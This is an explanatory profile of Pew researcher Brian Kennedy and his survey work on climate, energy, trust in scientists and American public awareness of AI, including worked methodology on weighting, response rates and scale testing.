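# Brian Kennedy of Pew Research Center and his surveys of American opinion on science and AI

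## Who Brian Kennedy is and how Pew makes a survey

Brian Kennedy is a political scientist and a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation that polls the public and takes no policy positions. He works on its science and society team, which studies what Americans think about science, health, climate, energy and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work concerns climate, energy and trust in scientists, and since 2023 he has also co-written several of Pew's main reports on public attitudes to AI. Most of these reports draw on the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 randomly recruited adults who answer Pew's surveys repeatedly.

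### Education and career

Kennedy has a bachelor's degree from Davidson College and a Ph.D. in political science from Michigan State University, according to his current staff biography, Pew Research Center's *Brian Kennedy*. The Org's *Brian Kennedy*, an entry in an online staff directory, also lists a master's degree from Michigan State.

For his doctoral research, *Describing and Explaining Cross-National Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Kennedy (2015) studied what shapes people's views of climate change around the world and how Americans' views compare. He used six cross-national surveys from 2005 to 2011: four rounds of the Global Attitudes survey by Pew, his future employer, plus the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. He analysed them with multilevel models, which separate differences among people in one country from differences between countries.

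People in most countries were concerned about climate change but not alarmed. Large majorities called it serious or dangerous, but far fewer ranked it above the economy, health care or local pollution, and many were reluctant to pay higher prices to address it. Citizens of rich countries were no more worried than citizens of poor ones. In rich countries, people on the left worried more than people on the right, but in low- and middle-income countries political leaning generally made little difference.

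Americans were more likely to dismiss the problem than people in other wealthy countries, and the gap between left and right was much wider. Kennedy also used American election studies from 2008 and 2012, and scored respondents by how many factual questions about government they answered correctly. As engagement with politics rose, liberals became more worried and conservatives less so, which he found in no other wealthy country. He argued that Americans were taking their cues from polarised politicians and media, and that the people who paid most attention picked up those cues best. The pattern fits that explanation, but survey data like these cannot show on their own that the politicians changed their positions first.

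Pew's biography gives no starting date, but he was there by the middle of 2015. His author page includes Pew Research Center's *5 key takeaways on what influences Americans’ views of science* (2015), a short article dated 1 July of that year, and the acknowledgments of the report it accompanied list him as a research associate. The current biography, Pew Research Center's *Brian Kennedy* (2017), mentions his "decade" at Pew and was last edited on 25 July 2025, according to its page record, which also suggests that he started in about 2015. He was still there on 29 October 2026, when Pasquini (2026), in *Acknowledgments*, listed him as a senior researcher on the team behind a Pew report on AI in healthcare.

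Pew has changed how it describes his specialties. The Org's entry lists him as an author of studies on energy and the environment, genetically modified food and biotechnology. A later Pew Research Center biography put climate, energy and trust in scientists first, and added that he was an expert in "methodological topics, including scale development". A scale is a set of questions whose answers combine into one score. The biography credited him with developing survey questions and scales on science knowledge and on awareness of AI in daily activities. The current version leaves this out and names only climate, energy, the environment and trust in science. It doesn't mention AI, though the 2026 healthcare credits show that he was still working on it.

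### Neutrality and authorship

Pew Research Center's rules bar it from taking sides on the questions it studies. It defines "nonadvocacy" as studying people's views without an agenda, and it makes no policy recommendations. Its aim, according to *Our Mission and Code of Ethics*, is "to inform, not to prescribe". The same code bars senior staff from partisan political activity, even on their own time. Pew does no work for hire. Its money comes from its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts, and other donors, and its own staff choose the topics.

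A finding in one of Kennedy's reports therefore describes the respondents' views, not his own. If a survey he worked on finds that more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, he might or might not share their worry. Someone still has to use judgement in deciding which questions to ask and how to word them, and Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, caution that question wording can introduce error or bias.

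More people work on a Pew report than its byline names. The byline of that 2023 report has three names, but its acknowledgments list a primary research team of six: Cary Funk (who then directed the science team), Alec Tyson, Kennedy, Giancarlo Pasquini, Alison Spencer and Emily Saks. Kennedy is not in the byline of the October 2026 healthcare report, which lists Eileen Yam, Emma Kikuchi and Pasquini, but he is one of the seven members of its research team. He has therefore contributed to more reports than his bylines show. The credits do not specify who did which task, so outsiders cannot tell from them who drafted a given question or ran a given analysis.

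Both reports also thank Pew's methodology team, whose first-listed member is Courtney Kennedy. She is a different person.

### How the American Trends Panel works

Pew set up the panel in 2014 and at first invited people to join at the end of telephone surveys that dialled random landline and mobile numbers. Since 2018 it has recruited by post. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses. It asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to complete a survey, then invites that person to join the panel. People cannot volunteer to join. Pew estimates the chance of being invited at about 1 in 26,000, since the country has more than 260 million adults and the panel has about 10,000 places.

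Members then receive surveys over several years, usually online and for a small payment each time. Pew used to lend tablets and data plans to people without internet access, but since mid-2024 new members have been able to choose telephone interviews instead. Many surveys go to only part of the panel. Pew invited all 12,448 active members to its December 2022 survey on awareness of AI, but the June 2026 survey behind the healthcare report went to 4,069.

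Surveying the same people repeatedly is cheaper than finding new ones, and it lets researchers follow how individuals change. But answering surveys could also change people, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has answered several surveys about AI, for example, may start to read about it and no longer resemble the public. A 2021 Pew study found little evidence of panel conditioning in media habits, party affiliation or how often people talked about politics, but it did find a slight rise in voter registration after people joined the panel.

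The people who answer never match the population exactly, so Pew weights them, counting some respondents more than others. Suppose that young adults make up a tenth of the respondents but a fifth of the population: each young adult's answers then count double. The real procedure, which Kennedy and colleagues set out for the December 2022 survey, has several stages:

- Each member starts with a base weight that reflects the chance of selection. Pew adjusts these weights for changes in how it recruited from year to year.
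- It then calibrates the weights until the panel matches outside benchmarks on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party, religion, voter registration, volunteering and frequency of internet use.
- It calibrates again among those who completed the particular survey, and trims the most extreme 1% of weights at each end so that no single respondent counts for too much.

Internet use is an important item on that list for a survey about technology, because people who are always online are likely to know more about AI than people who rarely go online.

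### Response rates and margins of error

Of the 12,448 members whom Pew invited in December 2022, 11,004 responded, or 88%. That figure leaves out everyone who dropped away earlier. Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey in the first place. Of those it then invited to the panel, 71% agreed to join, and 49% of the joiners were still active when the December survey began. The cumulative response rate is the product of all four stages:

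12% × 71% × 49% × 88% ≈ 3.7%, which Pew rounds to 4%.

For every 1,000 people at the start, about 120 answered the recruitment survey, 85 joined, 42 stayed and 37 completed the questionnaire. NORC, a research organisation that runs a competing panel, insists that response rates account for every stage. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in Panels* gives a made-up example of a panel that could advertise a 60% response rate by reporting only the last stage, when the true rate is 1.08%. Pew publishes both rates, which for June 2026 were 86% for the last stage and 3% overall, according to Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*.

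The margin of error deals with a separate matter, the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*). With 11,004 people that comes to 0.9 percentage points, but Kennedy and colleagues give 1.4. The difference is mostly the price of weighting: when some people count for much more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer of them. Running the formula backwards shows how high the price was:

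*n* = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.014)² = 4,900.

So the 11,004 respondents carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 4,900. Survey statisticians call the ratio between the two numbers, here about 2.2, the design effect. Because the published margin is rounded, the equivalent sample size could be anywhere from about 4,600 to 5,300.

The June 2026 survey was smaller, with 3,488 respondents, but lost much less precision. By the same arithmetic, its margin of error of 1.8 percentage points is what a simple random sample of nearly 3,000 would give. One reason for the improvement may be that Pew now retires some panel members from overrepresented groups, such as the highly educated, partly to avoid very uneven weights.

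These margins apply to the whole sample, and those for smaller groups are wider. The December 2022 survey reached only 930 adults under 30, compared with 3,367 aged 65 or over, and the margin for the younger group was 4.3 points. The margin is also wider for changes over time. If we treat the 2022 and 2026 surveys as separate samples, the margin on a change between them is √(1.4² + 1.8²), or about 2.3 points, so a shift of one or two points could easily be chance.

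### Can a 4% response rate be trusted?

The margin of error does not account for the possibility that the 4% of people who respond think differently from the 96% who do not. Before weighting, the resulting bias equals the share of people who do not respond multiplied by the difference between the two groups. If 50% of respondents were worried about something and 40% of the rest were, a survey with a 4% response rate would overstate worry by 9.6 percentage points. If the two groups felt the same, this bias would be zero at any response rate. After weighting, the remaining bias depends on how much the groups differ in ways that weighting does not correct.

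Pew's methodologists have tried to measure that. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, by Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, compared Pew's telephone polls, whose response rate had fallen to about 9%, with government-funded surveys that 60% or more of people answer. On 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health, the average gap was 2.8 percentage points in 2012 and 2.7 in 2016. Pew's figures for party identification were within 2 points of those from the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey. The polls overstated voter registration by about as much in 2014 as in 1996, when 37% of people responded. These results suggest that the response rate alone is a poor guide to bias.

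The same study found very large errors on civic life, though. In the telephone poll, 46% of people said they had worked with neighbours to solve a problem, against 8% in the government survey. People who agree to answer surveys also tend to take part in other activities. Keeter and colleagues reply that civic engagement has little connection with most of the opinions pollsters measure.

That study concerned telephone polls, and the panel's cumulative response rate is even lower. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* is a closer test. In 2021, Pew put the same questions to three randomly recruited panels, including the American Trends Panel, and to three opt-in samples, whose members sign up through advertisements or reward sites. It compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government sources. The random panels were off by 2.6 points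 on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from bogus respondents who answered "yes" to almost anything. Bogus respondents have since become harder to catch. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that AI-enabled bot farms now slip into opt-in polls. Dimock is Pew's president, and Pew was testing its own panel in 2021, but the benchmarks came from outside.

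The evidence is good enough to prefer Pew's panel to a cheap online poll and to take the large differences it finds seriously. It is weaker on the opinions Kennedy studies, because the benchmarks cover things like voting, health, work and family life, and there is no official count of how many Americans worry about AI or trust scientists. All three random panels also overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration. Pew's figures probably also overstate opinions that are more common among active citizens.

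## Reports on climate, food, biotechnology and trust in scientists, from 2016

Kennedy's early biography on The Org lists among his work three reports from 2016, on climate, food and technologies for enhancing the human body. He was then a research associate, a junior post, and wrote all three with Cary Funk, who later became director of the science and society team.

### The 2016 reports

*The Politics of Climate* (Funk and Kennedy, 2016), published in October, reported on a survey of 1,534 adults with a margin of error of 4 points. In the survey, 48% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, 31% attributed the warming to natural patterns and 20% saw no solid evidence of it. Among liberal Democrats, 70% had a lot of trust in what climate scientists told them about the causes of warming, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. (Pew counts independents who lean towards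 a party as part of it.) Of the conservative Republicans, 57% thought that scientists' desire to advance their careers influenced climate findings most of the time.

This distrust was mostly about climate research. When Pew asked about scientists in general, 34% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans had a great deal of confidence in them, a gap of 19 points, compared with 55 on climate research.

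Funk and Kennedy also scored people on nine questions about science. Democrats with high scores were especially likely to say that humans were warming the planet, but Republicans with high scores were no more likely to say so than other Republicans. Kennedy had found in his dissertation that Americans who knew more about politics were also further apart on climate.

Food did not divide the parties in the same way. *The New Food Fights* (Funk and Kennedy 2016), published on 1 December, drew on a Pew survey of 1,480 adults conducted during the same four weeks of May and June. Of these adults, 55% thought organic produce was healthier than conventional produce, and 39% thought genetically modified (GM) food was worse for health than other food. Republicans (39%) and Democrats (40%) were almost equally likely to think this of GM food. Opinion varied much more with how much people cared about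 the issue. Among the 16% who cared a great deal about GM food, 75% thought it was worse for health, compared with 17% of those who cared little or not at all. Those who cared a great deal trusted scientists about as much as others did but were much more suspicious of the food industry.

The third study had a harder task, because it asked about things that nobody could yet buy. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) came out on 26 July, with a byline of Funk, Kennedy and Elizabeth Podrebarac Sciupac. It covered 4,726 adults, whom Pew surveyed in March, and three possible technologies:

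- gene editing that gives a healthy baby a much lower risk of serious disease over its lifetime
- a computer chip in the brain that gives a healthy person a much better ability to concentrate and process information
- transfusions of synthetic blood that give a healthy person much greater speed, strength and stamina

Researchers were developing all three or testing them on patients in very limited circumstances, but not for use in healthy people. In the part on brain chips, for example, Pew Research Center gave people a short hypothetical scenario to read and then asked questions about it. The wording matters because the scenario may be all that a respondent knows about the subject, so Pew tested the questions and descriptions in 17 online pilot surveys in January and February 2016. It also held six focus groups.

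| Technology | Very or somewhat worried | Would want it | Would not want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing (for their baby) | 68% | 48% | 50% |
| Brain chip | 69% | 32% | 66% |
| Synthetic blood | 63% | 35% | 63% |

Opinions of synthetic blood depended on how much it would enhance people. While 47% called it an appropriate use of technology if it would bring people up to their own peak abilities, 28% did if it would take them far beyond any human known to date. These answers are best read as reactions to particular descriptions, and they are a poor guide to what people would do if a doctor offered them synthetic blood.

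### Cary Funk

Funk came to Pew from academic survey research. According to *Cary Funk*, a ScienceWriters conference biography, she had specialised in public understanding of science since 2001 and had directed the VCU Life Sciences Surveys, a series of national surveys on science and biotechnology. The 2016 enhancement report lists her as an associate director. By 19 November 2018, Pew's credits listed her as director of science and society research and Kennedy still as a research associate. She was one of Kennedy's co-authors on a 2022 report on trust in scientists, and she led the team when it began its work on awareness of AI.

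Funk had left by June 2025, when Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views on Energy at the Start of Trump’s Second Term* listed Eileen Yam as director and Kennedy as a senior researcher. She became a senior adviser at the Aspen Institute's Science & Society Program. Her author page at the magazine Nautilus, *Cary Funk*, describes her as an adviser at Aspen. The description is undated, but the earlier of the two articles on the page is from September 2024, so she may have moved by then.

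### Climate and energy since 2016

A single poll measures the level of support, such as 48%, and any bias in the sample distorts it. Repeating the question also measures the change, which is often more reliable. If Pew's panel always overstated support for wind and solar power by 5 points, a measured fall from 79% to 57% would really be a fall from 74% to 52%, but the change would still be 22 points. This works only if the bias and the question both stay about the same.

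Those 22 points are the main finding of Kennedy's energy series. Pew asks which should be the more important priority for America's energy supply: expanding wind and solar production, or expanding exploration and production of oil, coal and natural gas. The results from Pew Research Center (2026) go back to 2019:

| Survey | Wind and solar first | Oil, coal and gas first |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 77% | 22% |
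| April–May 2020 | 79% | 20% |
| April 2021 | 71% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 69% | 30% |
| May 2022 | 67% | 32% |
| May–June 2023 | 67% | 32% |
| May 2024 | 64% | 35% |
| April–May 2025 | 60% | 39% |
| March 2026 | 57% | 42% |

The latest drop was 3 points, barely more than chance could produce. But support has not risen in any of the seven surveys since 2020, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

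Most of the change came from Republicans. In June 2025, Kennedy, Kikuchi and Tyson reported in *Americans’ Views on Energy at the Start of Trump’s Second Term* that Republicans were far less supportive of renewable energy than during Donald Trump's first term. The share of Republicans who put fossil fuels first had risen from 35% in 2020 to 67%, according to Canary Media's coverage of the survey. In the next edition, *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), by Kennedy and Emma Kikuchi, that share was 71%. Only 28% of Republicans now gave priority to renewables, down from 65% in 2020, compared with 83% of Democrats. Republicans and those who lean towards them are about 46% of adults in Pew's recent surveys, so the 37-point fall among them would account for about 17 points of the 22-point national fall.

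The largest single drop, 8 points, came between the spring of 2020 and the spring of 2021, before Trump returned to office. In 2025, KVIA, a Texas television station, quoted Kennedy as saying "This isn't a new trend" and reported that he dated the shift to when Joe Biden took office. In the same story, Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, called the change a successful effort to tie renewable energy to the culture war. Pew's question cannot test that interpretation.

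Although Republicans have turned against some low-carbon sources, their support for nuclear power rose from 53% to 69% between 2020 and 2025. Democrats' support rose from 37% to 52%. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026) also reported smaller majorities for solar and wind and growing support for nuclear power, so Pew's trend is unlikely to be specific to its panel.

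Pew Research Center ran the 2026 survey a few weeks into the American military conflict with Iran, when petrol prices were rising. This timing could have influenced the answers, either by making domestic drilling more attractive or by making oil seem less dependable.

Beliefs about the cause of warming are harder to track because the question has changed. In March 2026, according to PureSource News, 48% of Americans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, the same share as in 2016. But the 2016 figure included people who only leaned towards that answer, while the 2026 survey let people say they were not sure, and 17% did. The matching figures therefore don't prove that opinion had not changed. The evidence for the party gap is stronger. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, from NCSE, an American group that defends science teaching, quotes Pew's finding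 that the gap was 54 points in 2026 and had been at least 46 in every survey since 2016.

Pew released more results from its 2026 climate polling in May. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that more than half of Americans called climate change a very or moderately big problem, but only a quarter expected countries to do enough about it.

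### Trust in scientists

Pew has asked the same question about scientists since 2016: how much confidence do you have in them "to act in the best interests of the public"? It asks the same about other groups. The table shows the answers for scientists and the military, from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Survey | Scientists: a great deal | Scientists: not too much or none | Military: a great deal |
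|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| January–February 2018 | 27% | 22% | 39% |
| November–December 2018 | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 12% | 38% |
| November 2020 | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| November–December 2021 | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| September 2022 | 28% | 23% | 29% |
| September–October 2023 | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 23% | 30% |
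| October 2025 | 28% | 22% | 31% |

The sharpest fall in confidence in scientists appeared in a survey of 14,497 adults in late 2021, which Kennedy, Alec Tyson and Funk reported on in February 2022. The share with a great deal of confidence had dropped from 39% to 29% in a year, according to Social Science Space's *Another COVID Casualty* (2022). By autumn 2023 it was 23%, and 27% of Americans had little or no confidence.

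Kennedy told CNN that year that trust had generally risen from 2016 until the start of the pandemic and then declined sharply (Viswanathan, *Americans’ trust in science declining, Pew survey says*). Pew's surveys also show the rise, although a little of it may be due to a change in method, since some people answered the 2016 survey by post and later ones were online. The surveys date the fall more exactly, since the national figure was still 39% in November 2020, eight months into the pandemic, and 10 of the 16 points were lost over the following year.

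While the overall share held steady at 39%, the two parties moved in opposite directions. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* that between April and November 2020 the share with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 27% to 22% among Republicans and rose from 52% to 55% among Democrats. Both parties then lost confidence in 2021. Democrats have since returned to about their pre-pandemic level, at 44% in October 2025 compared with 43% in January 2019. Republicans were at 13% in October 2025, half their pre-pandemic level.

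Before the pandemic, White adults had more confidence in scientists than Black adults. The decline among Republicans closed that gap. The share of White Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64%, while Black Americans' confidence is now about what it was five years ago.

In October 2025, 77% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, up 2 points since 2024 and 5 points since 2023, but below the 87% recorded in April 2020. Pew asked this question of only 2,565 people, half of its sample, so the margin of error is about 2.4 points rather than the 1.7 for the full survey. The rise since 2023 is probably not due to chance, though the rise since 2024 could be.

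Americans' answers to some questions about science seem to depend on who is president. In 2023, under Biden, 37% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said the United States was losing ground to other countries in science. By October 2025, after the Trump administration had cut research grants and the federal science workforce, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said so. 93% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans still called government spending on research worthwhile.

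### Why did trust fall?

The pandemic is the most obvious possible cause of the decline in trust, and outside experts have given CNN different explanations of how it had that effect. Katrine Wallace, an epidemiologist, blamed a flood of conflicting information on social media. Peter Hotez, a medical school dean, blamed a deliberate campaign by the far right to discredit scientists. Either could be correct, but repeated surveys like Pew's only record whose answers changed and when, not why they changed.

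Between November 2020 and late 2021, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell by 14 points, more than the drop for scientists. The same measure fell by 7 points for school principals and 6 for police officers. Explanations that involve only scientists, such as confusing advice about masks, cannot account for all of these declines. Kennedy pointed to this wider loss of trust when he discussed the 2026 report with Scientific American for its article *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Science, but Some Think the U.S. Is Lagging Behind*. He added that scientists have consistently ranked near the top of the groups Pew asks about, along with the military.

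Evidence from outside Pew supports this. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell sharply in 2022. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites this drop and describes it as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. But a general loss of trust does not explain why confidence in scientists recovered among Democrats and stayed low among Republicans. Something about science, or about how Republican politicians and media discussed it, probably mattered too. To find out what, researchers would need other evidence, such as experiments that vary what people hear about scientists, or repeated interviews that track what individuals heard before their trust changed.

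## Measuring what Americans know about AI, 2022 to 2024

AI is harder for Kennedy to ask about than scientists or wind turbines. Most people know what those are, but much of AI runs unseen inside other products. In the December 2022 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 27% of Americans thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, 28% about once a day or several times a week, and 44% less often. Many of the 44% probably had an email account with a spam filter, which uses AI to sort messages. Their answers show how often they noticed AI, and they may have used it much more often.

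The same survey therefore included a short test of whether people could identify AI in everyday products. Of those who got all six questions right, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. High scorers probably do use AI more, since they also spend more time online. But some of the gap must come from their being better at recognizing AI, and the question about use cannot separate the two effects.

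### The 2019 science knowledge scale

Pew had built a similar test for science. Kennedy and Hefferon (2019), in *What Americans Know About Science*, gave 11 multiple-choice questions to 4,464 adults. On the easiest question, 79% answered correctly about antibiotic resistance. On the hardest, 39% knew that the main components of antacids are bases. The average score was 6.7. People with postgraduate degrees averaged 9.1 and those with a high school education or less averaged 5.0, while Republicans and Democrats scored about the same.

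Eleven questions cover very little of science, so the scale is valid only if people who know more of these facts also know more science in general. As a check, Pew compared the scores with those from an earlier set of nine different questions and found that the two were highly correlated.

Kennedy was the first of two authors in the byline and one of four people on the research team. This is consistent with his later biography, which credits him with developing scales.

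### Six questions about everyday AI

Kennedy, Alec Tyson and Emily Saks published the AI version in February 2023, in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. Pew had surveyed 11,004 adults from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew first told respondents that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Each question offered one correct use of AI, three incorrect ones and "not sure".

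The hardest question asked which feature of email uses AI:

| Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Categorising a message as spam (correct) | 51% |
| Letting the user schedule a message for later | 13% |
| Marking a message as read after the user opens it | 5% |
| Sorting messages by time and date | 4% |
| Not sure | 27% |

All three wrong options are also automatic, but they follow simple fixed rules, so people had to know that AI is more than automation to get the question right.

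Some of the 51% must have guessed. If guessers chose at random among the four features, about 7% of respondents would have guessed the correct one, the same share that chose each wrong one on average. That would leave about 44% who knew the answer. The same correction lowers the share of correct answers on the other questions by 3 to 7 points.

The best-known use of AI was in fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep, which 68% identified. Chatbots for customer service came next (65%), then product recommendations (64%), security cameras that send an alert about an unrecognised person (62%) and playlist recommendations (57%). Overall, 30% of Americans got all six questions right, which Pew called high awareness. Another 38% got three to five right (medium) and 31% got two or fewer (low). The average was 3.7 correct answers.

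Among people with postgraduate degrees, 53% got full marks, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school education. The gap by income was about as wide, at 52% for upper-income and 15% for lower-income adults. Education and income tend to go together, and the report has no regression to separate their effects. The 2019 report did include one, for education, race, sex and age.

Men scored higher than women, with 38% of men and 23% of women answering every question correctly. Women were also more likely to choose "not sure" on every question, a pattern that earlier research found in tests of science and political knowledge. Part of the gap may come from men being more willing to guess. Adults aged 65 and over did worse than younger people, especially on the question about chatbots, which 45% of them answered correctly, compared with 75% of adults under 30. Republicans and Democrats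 scored about the same.

People who recognised more uses of AI were less worried about it, but still more often concerned than excited. Among those who answered every question correctly, 31% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 21% were more excited than concerned. Among low scorers, the figures were 42% and 12%.

### How Pew tested the scale

Adding up the answers makes sense only if the six questions measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who get one question right tend to get the others right too. If the questions vary about equally, as these do, alpha depends only on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of them, *r*:

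α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Pew's six-question AI scale had an alpha of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between questions. The science scale had a slightly higher alpha, 0.86, but it had 11 questions, and their average correlation was only about 0.36, so the AI questions are more closely related to each other. That isn't always better, because six questions about shopping recommendations would probably have an even higher alpha but would measure something much narrower.

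Pew also fitted a two-parameter logistic model, which estimates the probability *P* that a given person gets a given question right:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the person's awareness, in standard deviations above or below the average. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the level of awareness at which someone has a 50% chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance rises around that level.

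For the spam question, *a* is 2.14 and *b* is −0.02. For a person one standard deviation below average, θ − *b* is −0.98, so *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(2.10)), or about 11%. The chance is 51% for an average person and 90% for a person one standard deviation above average. The table gives the same calculation for all six questions.

| Question | *a* | *b* | Chance at θ = −1 | At θ = 0 | At θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
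| Fitness tracker | 2.58 | −0.57 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Chatbot | 2.50 | −0.48 | 21% | 77% | 98% |
| Security camera | 2.07 | −0.41 | 23% | 70% | 95% |
| Product recommendation | 3.47 | −0.40 | 11% | 80% | 99% |
| Playlist recommendation | 3.48 | −0.19 | 6% | 66% | 98% |
| Spam filter | 2.14 | −0.02 | 11% | 51% | 90% |

Adding up each column gives an expected score of 1.0 for the person below average, 4.3 for the average person and 5.8 for the person above average. Someone two standard deviations above average would score almost exactly 6. The scale therefore separates people with low awareness from average people very well, by more than three questions. But it can hardly distinguish a well-informed person from an expert, because both get nearly everything right.

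This happens because every question has a negative *b*. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that the scale has no harder item and provides less information about highly aware people. A question's information at a given level is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when the person is about as likely to get it right as wrong. Together, the six questions provide about 10.9 units of information at θ = −0.35, near where Pew found the scale most informative, but only 1.2 at θ = 1. Adding one question with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2.5 would provide another 1.6 units there, more than the existing six combined.

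The science scale had a similar weakness. Only its antacid question had a positive difficulty (0.34), and the scale was most informative about people slightly below average in science knowledge.

The two-parameter model also does not account for guessing, since the chance of a right answer can fall to zero. When Pew allowed for guessing in the 2019 scale, the fit improved somewhat but the other estimates barely changed.

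The scale is therefore good enough for comparing broad groups, such as people with and without degrees. But "high awareness" is a generous label for recognising six common uses of AI.

### Has the scale aged?

Pew wrote the questions before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The questions cover AI that works in the background, not programs that write text or make pictures. Some of the wrong answers may also become less clearly wrong, since a company can now use AI to write its FAQ page.

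Pew does not appear to have repeated or revised the scale. Its public quiz, Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, has the same six questions and compares visitors' scores with the December 2022 results. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) presents itself as an update on trends in AI awareness, but the questions that Pew Research Center (2025) published from that survey do not include the six. They track how much people have heard about AI and how often they think they interact with it:

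| Survey | Heard or read a lot about AI | Think they interact with AI less than several times a week |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 44% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | not published |
| February 2024 | not published | 50% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 43% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 38% |

Between December 2022 and February 2024, as chatbots spread, the share of Americans who thought they rarely interacted with AI rose by 6 points. The rise is too large to be chance, but it is unlikely that Americans were using less AI. Perhaps many people had come to think of "AI" as chatbots and stopped counting things like playlist recommendations. Pew could have checked this by asking the six questions again.

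In 2022, 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI got full marks, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing. If those rates had stayed the same, the increase in how much people had heard about AI would have raised the national figure from 30% to about 36% by June 2025. This is a rough guess, and the true figure could be lower, because people who have heard a lot about ChatGPT have not necessarily learned anything about spam filters.

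Pew tried a different test in May 2023. Its *Test your knowledge of digital topics* draws on a survey of 5,101 adults, with nine questions on AI, cybersecurity and technology companies. Far more people knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter than understood the technology behind ChatGPT, according to Brewminate's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, a repost of Pew's report. The ChatGPT result shows that it was possible to ask harder questions about AI.

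In a June 2025 Pew survey, 76% of people said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell pictures, video and text made by AI from human work, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. This is another self-report, and only a test could show whether people are better or worse at spotting AI-made pictures than they think.

### Opinions of nine uses of AI

Funk, Tyson and Kennedy (2023) used the same December 2022 survey for a second study, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*. Respondents rated each of nine uses of AI as a major advance for its field, a minor advance or not an advance. The results for each use cover only respondents who had heard of it.

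| Use of AI | Major advance | Minor advance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures in cells | 59% | 27% |
| Robots that perform parts of surgery | 56% | 22% |
| Helping to produce drought- and heat-resistant crops | 54% | 30% |
| Detecting skin cancer from images | 52% | 27% |
| Predicting extreme weather | 50% | 35% |
| Making images from keywords | 31% | 39% |
| Helping to decide doses of pain medication | 30% | 37% |
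| Chatbots for mental health support | 19% | 36% |
| Writing news articles | 16% | 28% |

People were much more impressed by AI in science than by AI that writes or gives emotional support. But this difference could partly reflect who had heard of each use. Someone who knows about protein prediction may follow science closely and think well of it. Only a third of respondents had heard of AI writing news articles, according to *Here's how Americans think AI will help the world* (World Economic Forum, 2023). Of that third, 16% called it a major advance, or about 5% of all adults. Articles about ChatGPT multiplied in the two months after the survey, and opinions of its uses may have changed quickly.

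### Should AI programs credit their sources?

Tyson and Kennedy wrote about generative AI again a year later, in Pew Research Center's *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* (26 March 2024). In a survey of 10,133 adults that February, 54% said programs like ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on, 14% said they don't, and about a third were not sure.

Support for crediting sources was higher when Pew gave specific examples. It was highest, at 75%, for a program that matches a journalist's words almost exactly, with 6% against and 19% unsure. Support was 67% for text or images in the style of a living author or artist, and 65% for the style of a famous author who died long ago. Even for a summary of information about the US population, 60% wanted credit.

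The narrow range, from 60% to 75%, suggests that many people see credit as a general courtesy rather than something owed only for copied work. Pew Research Center presented the findings alongside lawsuits in which authors, artists and news organisations accused AI companies of using their work without permission. The results are weak evidence about that dispute, because a program could credit an author without asking permission or paying.

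### Alec Tyson

Tyson co-wrote all three of these AI studies and was associate director of the science and society team. According to his Pew Research Center staff page, *Alec Tyson*, he has also written about partisanship, generations, climate change and trust in scientists. These subjects overlap heavily with Kennedy's.

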